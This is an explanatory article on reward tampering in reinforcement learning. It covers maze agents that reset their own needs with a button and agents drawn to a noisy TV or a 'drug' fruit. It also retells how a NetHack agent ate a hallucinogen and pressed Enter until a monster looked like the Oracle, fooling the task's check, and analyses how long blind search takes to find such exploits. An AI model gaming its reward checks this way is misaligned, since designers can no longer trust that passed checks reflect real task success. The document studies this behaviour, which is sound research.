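Only some runs used advantage normalisation. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action did than expected. Normalisation rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.

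| Task, growth rate and normalisation | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow, on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the count is 2 of 80 seeds with the button and 71 of 80 without it. The other nine seeds without the button all come from one setting, fast growth with normalisation, where the agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. This relieved the grasp need each time but let the other two needs grow. Agents that did the same at a rate of 1/20 had an average discounted return of −0.94, so their policy was also far from the best one.

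The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task's reward solved DoorKey on 11 of 20 seeds. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to 20, but also adding the button that resets them lowered it to 1.

Most of the help seems to come from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door. Agents whose needs never grew back learned DoorKey about as fast as agents whose needs did, first solving it after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000. The button largely removes those rewards. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their drive averaged between 0.02 and 0.04 over an episode. With drive that low, picking up the key earns almost nothing, whereas it would have earned 0.25 at the start.

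The button made learning harder than having no intrinsic reward at all, so losing the rewards can't be the whole explanation. Agents that never had any needs solved DoorKey on 11 seeds and KeyCorridor on 20, compared with 1 and 0 for agents with the button.

In DoorKey, agents with the button picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. They usually wandered until time ran out. In the replays, their discounted relief was 93% to 96% of the cap, but their total return was less than half of what the best solutions earn on the same layouts.

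### Why "PPO learned to tamper" says too much

Before training, Metoyer decided to label an agent a tamperer if it pressed the button at least once per episode, and a "tamper-looper" if it pressed more than five times. All 80 DoorKey agents met both conditions. But an agent that chooses among the seven actions at random presses the button on 1/7 of its steps, or about 91 times in a full episode, so any agent that fails to learn the task will earn both labels.

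The share of steps spent pressing is more informative. So is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 7, or 1.946, if all seven actions are equally likely. These are the medians for DoorKey at the end of training:

| Growth and normalisation | Share of presses | Same action when it does nothing | Entropy with the button | Entropy without it |
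|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on | 0.061 | 0.000 | 1.878 | 0.067 |
| Slow, off | 0.096 | 0.081 | 1.935 | 1.138 |
| Fast, on | 0.270 | 0.000 | 1.844 | 0.290 |
| Fast, off | 0.189 | 0.019 | 1.934 | 0.598 |

Every group with the button stayed close to random behaviour. At the slow rate, the agents pressed less often than chance, and without normalisation they pressed barely more often than agents for which the action did nothing. At the fast rate, they pressed more often than chance. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, its policy stayed diffuse, and its rate of pressing adjusted to the growth rate.

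That adjustment is some evidence that the agents learned about the button. With normalisation, they pressed it about once every 16 steps at the slow rate and once every 4 at the fast rate, so a need grew by about 0.1 between presses at either rate. Without normalisation, the corresponding figures were 0.07 and 0.13, a much looser match.

In REALab, agents seldom disturbed the blocks by accident, so frequent tampering was a clear sign of learning. In the maze, the accidental rate is already high, and half of the groups ended up below it.

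The two DoorKey agents that succeeded with the button both started from the same seed number, one at each growth rate. They pressed it on 7% and 22% of their steps. Since an agent can press often and still solve the task, the other agents' failures must come from how the button affected learning.

### What a price per press changes

Metoyer then charged for every press, using DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on:

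| Cost per press | Solved | Share of presses | Median episode length | Agents pressing at least once per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 | 635 steps | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.043 | 627 steps | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.010 | 35 steps | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.000 | 22 steps | 0 of 20 |

On the smaller board, the ideal agent stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114, because pressing gains it so little. But it solves the task at every penalty, including 0, so the penalty must have worked by making the task easier to learn, not by making it worthwhile.

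The likely reason is that aimless pressing loses reward when each press carries a penalty. An agent that presses 91 times per episode loses 0.91 at a penalty of 0.01 per press, which is not much more than the reward it can collect by relieving its needs. At a penalty of 0.1 it loses 9.1, so it gains much more by pressing less. When it presses less, its needs build up again, and the key and the door give almost as much reward as they would without the button.

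A penalty for pressing also changes which presses bring an immediate net gain. At the slow rate, if nothing else relieves the needs, a press offsets a penalty of 0.01 about 10 steps after the previous press, and a penalty of 0.1 after about 30 steps. The first press of an episode still gains 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 at the 0.1 penalty, which may be why 7 of the 20 agents kept pressing at that penalty while solving the task. With a penalty of 1, a press at the start loses 0.25.

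Agents learned more slowly with the button than without it. Averaged over all of training, their success rate was 0.60 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.82 with a penalty of 1, compared with 0.90 without the button. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear how sharp the change is or whether it occurs at the ideal agent's threshold.

Penalising tampering also requires detecting it. In this experiment the program counted every button press exactly, whereas the agent in REALab learned to evade a trained detector.

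### Easy relief and a rare goal

In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents with the button reached the goal at least once during training, and the median first contact came at step 27,344 of 2 million, so they did not fail because they never found the goal. Reaching it was the more rewarding outcome, but training with PPO did not lead them to do so often.

Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. A nearly random agent presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already gets most of the available relief and can gain more mainly by learning when to press. Presses also bring relief immediately and often, while a wandering agent seldom reaches the goal, so relief sets the scale for the normalised advantages and the goal counts for less.

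The formula for the reward makes the first step plausible. If an agent presses the button at random on a seventh of its steps and nothing else relieves its needs, its expected discounted relief at the slow rate is about 0.69, or 92% of the cap. The trained agents collected 0.69 with normalisation and 0.71 without it, so PPO gained almost nothing over random pressing, which was already close to the most the button could provide. At the fast rate, the same calculation gives about 0.54, while the trained agents collected 0.72 and 0.70. Better timing probably explains part of that difference, though other sources of relief would also raise the random agent's figure.

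A simplified example shows how normalisation could weaken the learning signal for reaching the goal. PPO here learned from batches of 512 steps. Suppose the step that reaches the goal has an advantage of 1 and the other 511 have 0. The standard deviation is 0.044, so normalisation raises the goal's advantage to about 23. If relief scatters the other advantages with a standard deviation of 0.1, the goal's normalised advantage is about 9. The signal for reaching the goal is then less than half as strong, and it competes with hundreds of small signals about the button.

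The training logs are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. With normalisation on, the share of presses first rose, to 0.25 at the slow rate and 0.71 at the fast rate after 200,000 steps, and later fell to 0.061 and 0.270. Relief therefore dominated early learning, at least at the fast rate. But the runs without normalisation also failed, and the account's last step doesn't apply to them. Those runs can't show whether the account is right, because without normalisation even agents that had only the task's reward didn't solve DoorKey on any of 20 seeds.

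Metoyer at first expected agents to partly learn the task and then give it up for the button, and predicted in writing that this would happen in at least a fifth of the seeds that reached the goal and later failed. It happened in 7 of 77. In all seven, button pressing rose before success fell, but in the great majority of the 77, the agent had never partly learned the task.

Other predictions failed too. Metoyer recorded most of them before training, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were wrong. Metoyer predicted that at a price of 0.1, 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing the button and only 3 would solve the task, but 7 kept pressing and all 20 solved it. Metoyer also expected needs that grow back to speed up learning, but they did not. Agents in KeyCorridor were expected to drop and re-grab the key as they had in DoorKey, but they stopped doing this early in training and solved the task. These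 failures are a reason for some caution about the untested account.

The result is robust across seeds, but it covers only two small tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. That configuration included a small bonus for keeping the policy varied, and Metoyer didn't test whether the agents would have stayed so close to random without it. The software also failed to register door openings during each environment's first episode. This doesn't affect the cap, but its effect on learning is unknown.

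### The noisy television and the drug fruit

Two older experiments also gave agents an easy source of reward that did nothing for the task. One is the "noisy TV" experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Its agents received a curiosity reward, which is higher when they predict their next observation less accurately. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room, PPO never found the goal without the curiosity reward, but with it, PPO usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

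The television gives the agent intrinsic reward on demand, as the button does, but unlike the button's relief, this reward has no cap, because every random channel is as hard to predict as the last. Staying with the television can therefore be the best policy for the reward as written. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a simple machine. At the start, the agent chooses between learning whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a randomly changing display switched on. The policies that earn the most prediction-error reward are exactly those that choose the display.

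A better learner would make that problem worse, so fixing it requires changing the reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction errors, since practice doesn't make random noise easier to predict. In Metoyer's mazes, the reward already favoured solving the task.

The other experiment, in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), modelled addiction. Q-learning agents were trained to play Snake on an eight-by-eight board, where eating a seed earns 20 points and makes the snake one square longer. The board also had a "drug" fruit. In one version, the fruit earned 1.5 times as much as a seed and lengthened the snake by 4 squares. In another, it earned 6 times as much and added 8 squares. A longer snake is more likely to run into itself, so eating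 the fruit trades later reward for immediate reward.

Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents for which the fruit did nothing. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre policy that more exploration would have improved. Poor learning also explains Metoyer's result better than a preference for the easy reward does.

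The experiment also doesn't test the theory that came with it. Behzadan and colleagues showed that addiction would be guaranteed if (k − 1)/γ exceeded 60 on this board, where k is the drug's reward relative to a seed's. They describe the stronger drug as meeting this condition, but with k at 6 and γ at 0.9, the left side is only 5.6. To meet it, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. Their second condition would also require the drug to lengthen the snake by more than 55 squares on a 64-square board.

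## A NetHack agent that hallucinates its goal

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent learned to tamper through a much longer sequence of actions than in Metoyer's mazes, where the button was always one action away. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat a hallucinogen and wait until another monster looked like the Oracle. None of the earlier agents trained on the same task had discovered this method.

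### The Oracle task

NetHack is a 1987 game that draws its dungeon as a grid of text symbols. The player has to explore more than 50 levels, find food, and fight or avoid monsters. The game generates a new dungeon every time. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) adapted the game for reinforcement learning and added a set of smaller tasks. In the Oracle task, the agent receives no reward for progress along the way and a reward of 50 when it reaches the Oracle, who lives between the fifth and ninth levels.

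According to D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, the program counts the task as solved if the map on the screen shows the Oracle's symbol in a cell next to the agent's. Normally only the Oracle has that symbol. But the map shows what the player's character sees, and a hallucinating character sees each monster as another one chosen at random.

Making the character hallucinate is therefore input tampering, because the reward rule stays the same but is applied to a false map. The agent sees the same false map, but this does it little harm because the episode ends as soon as the check succeeds.

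### What the agent learned to do

The agent came from Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, who trained it on the task's reward plus a second reward based on a language model's preferences. It passed the check in about 30% of episodes, a surprisingly high rate for such a hard task. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It did the following:

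1. It survived on the first level for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold.
3. It immediately ate the corpse.
4. The word "Hallu" appeared at the bottom of the screen, and monsters began to take on random appearances.
5. It found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even though the monster might attack.
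6. The monster's appearance kept changing. In the paper's example, it looked like a Yeti at one point and later like the Oracle, which completed the task.

A reader of D'Oro's post objected that this should rarely work. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so if the hallucination picks a new one each turn, the agent would need about 137 turns next to a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle. A beginner's character is unlikely to survive that long beside an attacking monster, and the hallucination lasts only about 200 turns.

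One of the paper's two lead authors then found the explanation by looking more closely at the agent's behaviour. Pressing Enter changes the appearance of hallucinated monsters without game time passing, so they can't attack. The agent stood next to a monster and pressed Enter until it looked like the Oracle. If all 385 appearances are equally likely, this takes 385 presses on average, and 1,000 presses are enough 93% of the time.

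### A reward for signs of progress

The second reward, which gives the Motif method its name, is an exploration bonus. Most exploration bonuses depend on how unfamiliar a situation is to the agent, but this one depends on whether a language model would rate the situation as a good sign. Klissarov and colleagues produced the bonus in two stages and then trained the agent on it.

They first collected about 10 million observations from games played by other agents, which had trained for a billion steps to raise the game score. NetHack sometimes displays a short message about what has just happened, such as "You find a hidden door." The researchers showed the messages from 500,000 pairs of observations to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They instructed it to prefer play that raises the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. For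 each pair, it chose one message or neither.

They then trained a small network to predict a reward from a message, using the same formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues had used for human choices between clips. Messages with a below-average prediction (the lower half) earn nothing. For the others, the reward is

r(message) / N³,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance therefore earns an eighth of the reward of the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Without this division, agents playing for score got stuck in endless loops, trying to use objects that their controls didn't let them use.

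Finally, they trained the agent with PPO on a weighted sum of the two rewards. The task's reward had a weight of 10, so passing the check added 10 × 50 = 500. The message reward had a weight of 0.1, so a message with a predicted reward of 1 added 0.1 the first time it appeared, and it took 5,000 such messages to match one success.

In the TalkRL podcast interview *Pierluca D'Oro and Martin Klissarov on Motif and RLAIF*, Klissarov describes letting the agent run "for billions of iterations" and "find all the cracks". *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), which compares Motif with a later method, trained every agent for 2 billion steps. The PPO software runs at about 20,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps take a little more than a day.

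### Why earlier agents missed it

Neither reward was enough by itself, and other exploration bonuses did not help:

| What the agent learned from | Result on the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| The task's reward only | Never passed the check |
| The task's reward and a bonus for unfamiliar situations (three methods) | No meaningful progress |
| The task's reward and an equal reward for every message | No meaningful progress |
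| The language model's reward only | Never passed the check |
| The task's reward and the language model's reward | Passed in about 30% of episodes |

The 30% is an average over ten seeds. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case in their 2026 collection, give the success rate as 40%.

An agent with only the task's reward gets 0 until its first success, so it has nothing to learn from before then. It doesn't learn to fight or find food, and it dies long before it is likely to have met, killed and eaten a yellow mold. Küttler and colleagues trained model-free agents on the task for a billion steps, with five runs for each of four characters. The agents found the Oracle in only one episode, by luck. Even on a separate task that rewarded eating, the longest-lived character survived for only 1,713 steps on average.

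Küttler and colleagues also tried random network distillation, which gives the agent a larger bonus for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. They hoped the bonus would form "reward bridges" that lead the agent from one source of task reward to the next. It raised one character's success at the easier task of finding the stairs by 14 percentage points, but it did not help with the Oracle.

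They suspect that rewarding novelty is not enough in NetHack because almost everything in a newly generated dungeon is unfamiliar. The bonus then does little to separate useful unfamiliar things from useless ones, a milder form of the noisy-television problem. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a Pokémon agent that was rewarded for new screens. It stayed in its starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing them.

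The language model's reward was more selective. The messages it scored highest included "You kill the newt!" and the prompt that appears when a player tries to eat a corpse on the floor. The agent could therefore earn reward for killing monsters and eating corpses before it had passed the check. These steps were themselves rewarded, unlike the preparatory step in the earlier Q-learning example.

Agents trained on the same language model reward also survived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience than agents trained on the game score. The agents trained on the game score tended to rush down the stairs, where stronger monsters killed them. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, new monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent that survives on the first level gets many chances to meet a yellow mold.

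The agent still had to discover the last steps by trial and error. The language model's reward discouraged one of them, because the agent earned more for killing the nearby monster than for leaving it alone. But once an agent is hallucinating, it can pass the check by accident. If the reader's figure of 385 is right, an agent that spends 50 turns next to monsters while hallucinating has about a 12% chance of seeing the Oracle.

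These accidents must have been rare at first, since agents with only the language model's reward reportedly never passed the check. The agent could still learn from them, though. Over 2 billion steps, at 2,000 steps per episode, an agent plays a million episodes. Success in one episode out of 10,000 would barely show in the success rate, but the agent would receive the reward of 500 about a hundred times. PPO could then make the behaviour that led to it more likely.

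According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif researchers suspect that their method searched more deeply than earlier ones and so exposed the agent to rarer game mechanics. Another result supports this. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter language model with 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, the agents passed the check much less consistently. The researchers don't report how many successes were hallucinated, but nearly all the successes with the largest model must have been, because that agent hardly ever left the first level.

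An agent's controls also affect what it can discover. The ICLR Blogposts article argues that the standard interface keeps agents from using much of NetHack, for instance because many can't see the menus they open. Klissarov and colleagues added an action that let the agent eat items it was carrying. The agent in their example ate the mold's corpse where it fell, so the new action may not have mattered here. But giving agents access to more of the game would probably let them find other exploits as well as better ways to play.

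### When the task or the prompt changed

Klissarov and colleagues then changed the check to require the character to be next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. Their agent still learned the task, though with a lower success rate. It could learn to reach the Oracle without hallucinating, but in the original task hallucinating was the easier way to get the same reward. The new check fixed only one known flaw, as the white lines did in the robot-hand case.

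Rewording the language model's instructions had a more surprising effect. The researchers wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. They had the model label the same pairs using this prompt, trained a new reward on its answers, and used that reward to train an agent on the original, exploitable Oracle task. This agent went down through the dungeon to look for the Oracle.

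The check and its reward were the same for both agents, so both could have earned it by hallucinating. The new labels changed which behaviour earned reward early in training, and this probably determined which route the agent learned first. But the two prompts gave similar results on the game-score task.

This also suggests that a stronger search does not always find more exploits. The second agent was capable enough to go after the real Oracle, which earlier agents had not managed, yet it did not learn to hallucinate. Whether a search finds an exploit seems to depend on which behaviours it favours as well as how many it can reach. A designer would have had little chance of predicting from the two prompts which one would lead to tampering.

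Klissarov and colleagues call the original result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when combined. The language model's reward seemed fairly harmless by itself. Agents trained on it killed their own pets 33% of the time, compared with 99% for agents trained on the game score. But the language model's reward also taught the agent skills that let it exploit a flaw in the task's reward.

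### Knowledge of the game without knowledge of the check

PPO is model-free, and nobody told the agent how the program checked for the Oracle. But the agent's reward drew on a language model's knowledge of NetHack, which guided the search.

Llama 2 could describe the game's goal and many of its rules when asked. But in the TalkRL interview, D'Oro attributes most of Motif's success to common sense, such as knowing that monsters are usually dangerous. Klissarov adds that the model's preferences were almost always about the future. For instance, it preferred finding a hidden door because there might be more rooms behind it. He takes this as evidence that the language model has an abstract model of the world. If so, the reward gave a model-free agent the benefit of the language model's predictions.

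However, those predictions were about ordinary play. The prompt didn't mention the Oracle or the check. The language model received only messages from other agents' games, and it had made all its choices before the Oracle agent began training. It presumably preferred messages about corpses because food keeps a character alive. It also could not have carried out the trick itself, since a language model made no progress when the researchers had it play NetHack directly.

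The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn a long, elaborate way to tamper without a model of its reward process, but much weaker evidence about what unguided exploration can find. The most useful comparison is the agent that earned the same reward for every message, which gave it a bonus for making things happen but no information about which events were good. It made no meaningful progress, so the tampering agent's success appears to have depended on general knowledge of the game, at least with this amount of training.

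Such knowledge can also lead an agent away from an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that first learned to imitate human players from online videos and then trained by reinforcement learning. A glitch let it make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, even though the agent couldn't use it. The agent learned to exploit the glitch and failed to learn even how to craft a simple wooden pickaxe.

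Agents that started from a version trained on the first few minutes of human play did not do this. Players often craft basic tools in those minutes, and the researchers think this gave the agents a stronger habit of crafting properly. With real tools, the agents could collect more valuable materials, which earned far more reward than the glitch.

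## How long blind search takes to find a way to tamper

The NetHack agent found its hallucinated Oracle with help from rewards based on a language model's knowledge of the game. Without such help, the length of the search depends mostly on how many unlikely actions the agent has to take before tampering earns any reward.

Imagine a switch that raises the agent's reward, but only after an exact sequence of k actions. The agent has 5 actions to choose from, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. If it picks every action at random, it completes the sequence with probability (1/5)^k, so it needs 5^k attempts on average:

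| Length of the sequence, k | Average attempts, reward only at the end | Average attempts, small reward at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 625 | 20 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 30 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |

Four in five attempts fail at the first action, so 15,625 attempts take only about 19,500 steps. The software that trained the NetHack agent ran at 20,000 steps per second. At that speed, finding a sequence of six actions takes about a second, ten actions ten minutes, 15 actions 22 days, and 20 actions about 190 years. Osei's cleaning robot, by contrast, could hide dirt with a single action.

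Some ordinary games have the same structure. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) break the path to that game's first reward into five stages: climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder to a key. The probabilities of the stages multiply, and an agent that moves at random gets the key about once in half a million steps.

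### A reward at every stage

The last column of the table shows the case where every correct action earns a small reward. The agent then needs five tries on average to find the one correct action out of five at each stage, so the whole sequence takes 5k attempts on average. The number of steps grows faster, because each attempt repeats the stages that the agent already knows, and reaches 105 for k = 6. These figures assume that the agent learns from a single reward and makes no random moves in the stages it has learned, so real learners would be slower.

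Starting the agent near the end of the sequence has a similar effect. Salimans and Chen tested this on the "blind cliff walk", a row of N states where one of two actions leads forward, the other drops the agent off a cliff, and only the last state gives a reward. Learning time grew exponentially with N when the agent began from the usual start. It grew only with the square of N when the agent began one step from the end and the starting point moved back each time the agent learned to reach the reward from there.

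Salimans and Chen then applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, using one recorded game that scored 71,500. They trained 1,024 copies of the agent in parallel and moved the starting point back whenever at least a fifth of the copies matched the recording from there. The finished agent scored 74,500. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature they had not known about.

Tampering can become easier to find in the same way. A long sequence of actions protects a switch only if the agent has to discover all of it. If the ordinary task often leaves the agent one action away from the switch, it has to discover only that action.

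### Rare departures from a settled policy

An agent that has already learned a task explores much less than one that moves at random. Suppose it takes its preferred action 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of 6 actions at random. Any particular action that it does not prefer then has a probability of 0.05 × 1/6 = 1/120. The table shows how often several such departures would occur in a row, and what to expect in 100 million steps, roughly the length of most of the training runs by Uesato and colleagues:

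| Specified departures in a row | Average frequency | Expected number in 100 million steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Once in 14,400 steps | 6,944 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | Once in 1.7 million steps | 58 | Almost 100% |
| 4 | Once in 207 million steps | 0.48 | 38% |
| 5 | Once in 25 billion steps | 0.004 | 0.4% |

In a run of this length, the agent is very likely to make a sequence of three departures and very unlikely to make one of five. These figures assume the agent could begin the sequence at any step. If it is in the right place on only 1% of steps, the chance of making the three departures at least once falls to 44%.

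The number of departures from the agent's policy matters much more than the length of the sequence. Suppose tampering takes ten actions, but the policy already favours seven of them. Each of those seven has a probability of about 0.96, so the whole sequence occurs about once in 2.3 million steps, which is not much less often than the three departures alone. An agent that has learned to open doors and carry objects may therefore be close to finding a way of tampering that would have taken an untrained agent an enormous number of attempts.

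However, agents explore more early in training. An agent that picks at random from all 6 actions makes any given sequence of four choices once every 1,296 steps on average, which is 160,000 times as often as the settled agent. If an agent's exploration falls during training, as Rainbow's did on the tomato board, most of its chances to find an unlikely sequence come early.

### Locks, chains and lower bounds

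Theorists call a problem like the switch a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. In its version, one action keeps the agent in a special state during the first half of an episode, and any other action takes the agent out of that state for the rest of the episode. If all of a Q-learning agent's values start at zero, none of them changes until the agent has completed the whole sequence once, so it learns nothing from the failed attempts before that.

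This makes simple exploration much worse for sequences of choices than for single choices. When each choice stands alone, ε-greedy exploration learns more slowly than the best methods but still works reasonably well. On a combination lock, the reward it loses can grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

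Even so, random exploration works well on many practical tasks. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain this with a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap:

α = (improvement from switching to a better policy) / √c.

For an agent with a table of values, c is the largest ratio between how often the better policy or the current greedy policy takes a given action in a given situation and how often the exploring agent does. α is calculated using the better policy that makes it largest. The number of episodes before the agent abandons its current policy grows roughly as 1/α², and Dann and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for ε-greedy agents.

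In the worst case, c is (A/ε)^H, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 6 actions and 5% exploration, this is 120^H, the same growth as in the table above. But the agent only needs to find a better policy, not the best one. Suppose an episode's total reward is at most 1, and one way of tampering adds 0.5 but takes three departures, while another adds 0.05 and takes one. Then 1/α² is about 120³/0.5² = 6.9 million for the first and 120/0.05² = 48,000 for the second. A learner can therefore start tampering for a small gain that takes few departures long before it could have found the larger one, which may then take fewer departures to reach.

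Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, separates the time needed to reach an action from the time needed to learn its value. Peng studies an agent that collects experience with a fixed policy and wants all its values to be correct to within an error e. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps that suffices is

h + H⁴/(μ × e²).

Here H is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99, and μ is the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes the rarest action in any situation. The term h is a hitting time, the average wait before the agent reaches a given situation and action, taken from the least favourable starting point. (Peng calculates it for the agent's path run backwards.)

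Peng also proves that no rule for setting the learning rate can remove the wait for the rarest action, because the agent cannot learn the value of an action it has never tried. The second term is larger when μ is small, so a rare action can slow learning again after the agent has found it. The result is about estimating every action's value accurately, but an agent can learn to use a switch without knowing its value precisely.

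### Why one find may not be enough

When a Q-learning agent completes the six-action sequence for the first time, only the value of the last action rises. The fifth action's value rises the next time the agent gets as far as the sixth stage, which takes five correct actions. The fourth action's value rises after that, and so on back to the start. If the agent keeps moving at random, this takes

5⁶ + 5⁵ + 5⁴ + 5³ + 5² + 5 = 19,530 attempts

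on average. The first find accounts for 80% of them, so carrying the value backwards adds relatively little.

A settled agent must also learn to value the switch above the task, which already earns it reward. Suppose the switch gives a reward of 100 and takes three departures to reach, and continuing the task is worth 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last action's value rises from 0 to 10 the first time the agent finds the switch, 19 the second time and 27 the third. So the agent would need to find the switch three times, taking about 5 million steps, before it preferred that action. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would need to find it 23 times, taking about 40 million steps.

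PPO limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. In the version that Uesato and colleagues used, the training objective gives no further credit once an action's probability has risen by a fifth. Suppose the three actions each start with a probability of 1/120, and those probabilities rise by a fifth each time the agent finds the way to tamper. After the first find they are 1/100, and the next find takes a million steps on average instead of 1.7 million. Each find shortens the wait for the next one, so the waits add up to about 4.1 million steps. That total holds only if no other experience lowers the probabilities in between, which is a generous assumption when finds are a million steps apart.

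An agent that stores its experience can learn more from a single find. DQN keeps past steps in a replay memory and learns from them repeatedly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard setup, in which the memory holds the last million steps and the agent learns from each one eight times on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, eight repeats of one find would raise the value of the switch from 0 to 57, above the task's 20. However, the memory keeps the find for only a million steps. If finds occur once in 1.7 million steps on average, the chance of another find within that time is about 44%.

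An agent can also find a reward but rarely learn from it because its memory holds mostly failures. Schaul and colleagues tested this on the blind cliff walk by giving the agent a memory of every possible sequence of actions, only one of which succeeded. According to *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019), which repeated the experiment, a walk with n states gives 2^(n+1) − 2 stored steps. With 16 states, only one of the 131,070 steps carries the reward, so an agent that samples steps uniformly from memory sees the reward about once in 131,070 updates.

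Schaul and colleagues instead replayed the steps where the result differed most from the agent's current estimate. This reduced the number of updates by orders of magnitude. A large reward from tampering would be far from the estimate of an agent that had never tampered, so this method should help it learn from a rare find. But in their Atari experiments they also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so a switch that gave a reward of 100 would count no more than an apple that gave 1.

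### A corridor that costs something to enter

So far, failed attempts have cost nothing. Now suppose that the switch is at the end of a corridor. Entering costs 1, the switch pays 100, and the agent has to take three correct actions inside, with 5 to choose from each time. An agent that knew the sequence would gain 99 from every visit. An agent that moves at random inside the corridor succeeds once in 125 entries, so its average gain is

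100/125 − 1 = −0.2.

Entering is a mistake for the agent as it is now, and a learner that judges entering by its average result will do it less often. There is an 85% chance that its first 20 entries all fail. Similarly, in Metoyer's mazes, a penalty for each press changed what agents learned, although solving the task was always the best policy.

Entering the corridor becomes worthwhile once more than 1% of entries succeed. Learning one of the three actions is enough, because it raises the success rate to 1 in 25 and the average gain to 3. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent learns at least one of them before it stops entering the corridor.

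The average update of a policy gradient method favours the corridor. The correct first action raises the expected payoff from 0.8 to 4. If the agent enters half the time, the average push toward that action is about six times as strong as the average push away from the entrance. But all of the push toward the correct action comes from the one entry in 125 that succeeds. If the agent updates its policy after every 10 entries, 92% of its early batches contain only failures. With 1,000 entries per batch, each early batch contains eight successes on average. Larger batches therefore make the agent more likely to learn the sequence before it stops entering the corridor.

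With Q-learning, the difficulty is instead reaching the first success. The value of an action is based on the best value recorded in the next situation, so a single success can eventually raise the entrance's estimated value to 99, even if the agent still fails most of the time. Until that success, the agent takes a loss every time it enters. An agent that enters only when it explores, at one chance in 120, would pass the entrance about 15,000 times before first succeeding.

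### Exploring with a purpose

*A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected exploration, which picks random actions regardless of what the agent has learned, and directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned to decide what to try. The exponential waits above come from undirected exploration. Random moves also tend to cancel each other out, and *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) notes that efficient exploration must be consistent over many steps.

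*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an example much like the corridor. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. It can reach and open the chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right at every step. The chest is equally likely to contain a treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1. Each move to the right reduces the total reward by 0.01/N, so a successful trip to the treasure yields 0.99. The diver also has to learn which of its two actions means "right" on each square.

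| How the diver explores | Episodes needed to learn |
|---|---|
| It maximises expected reward and never explores | It may never learn |
| It adds random actions | About 2^N |
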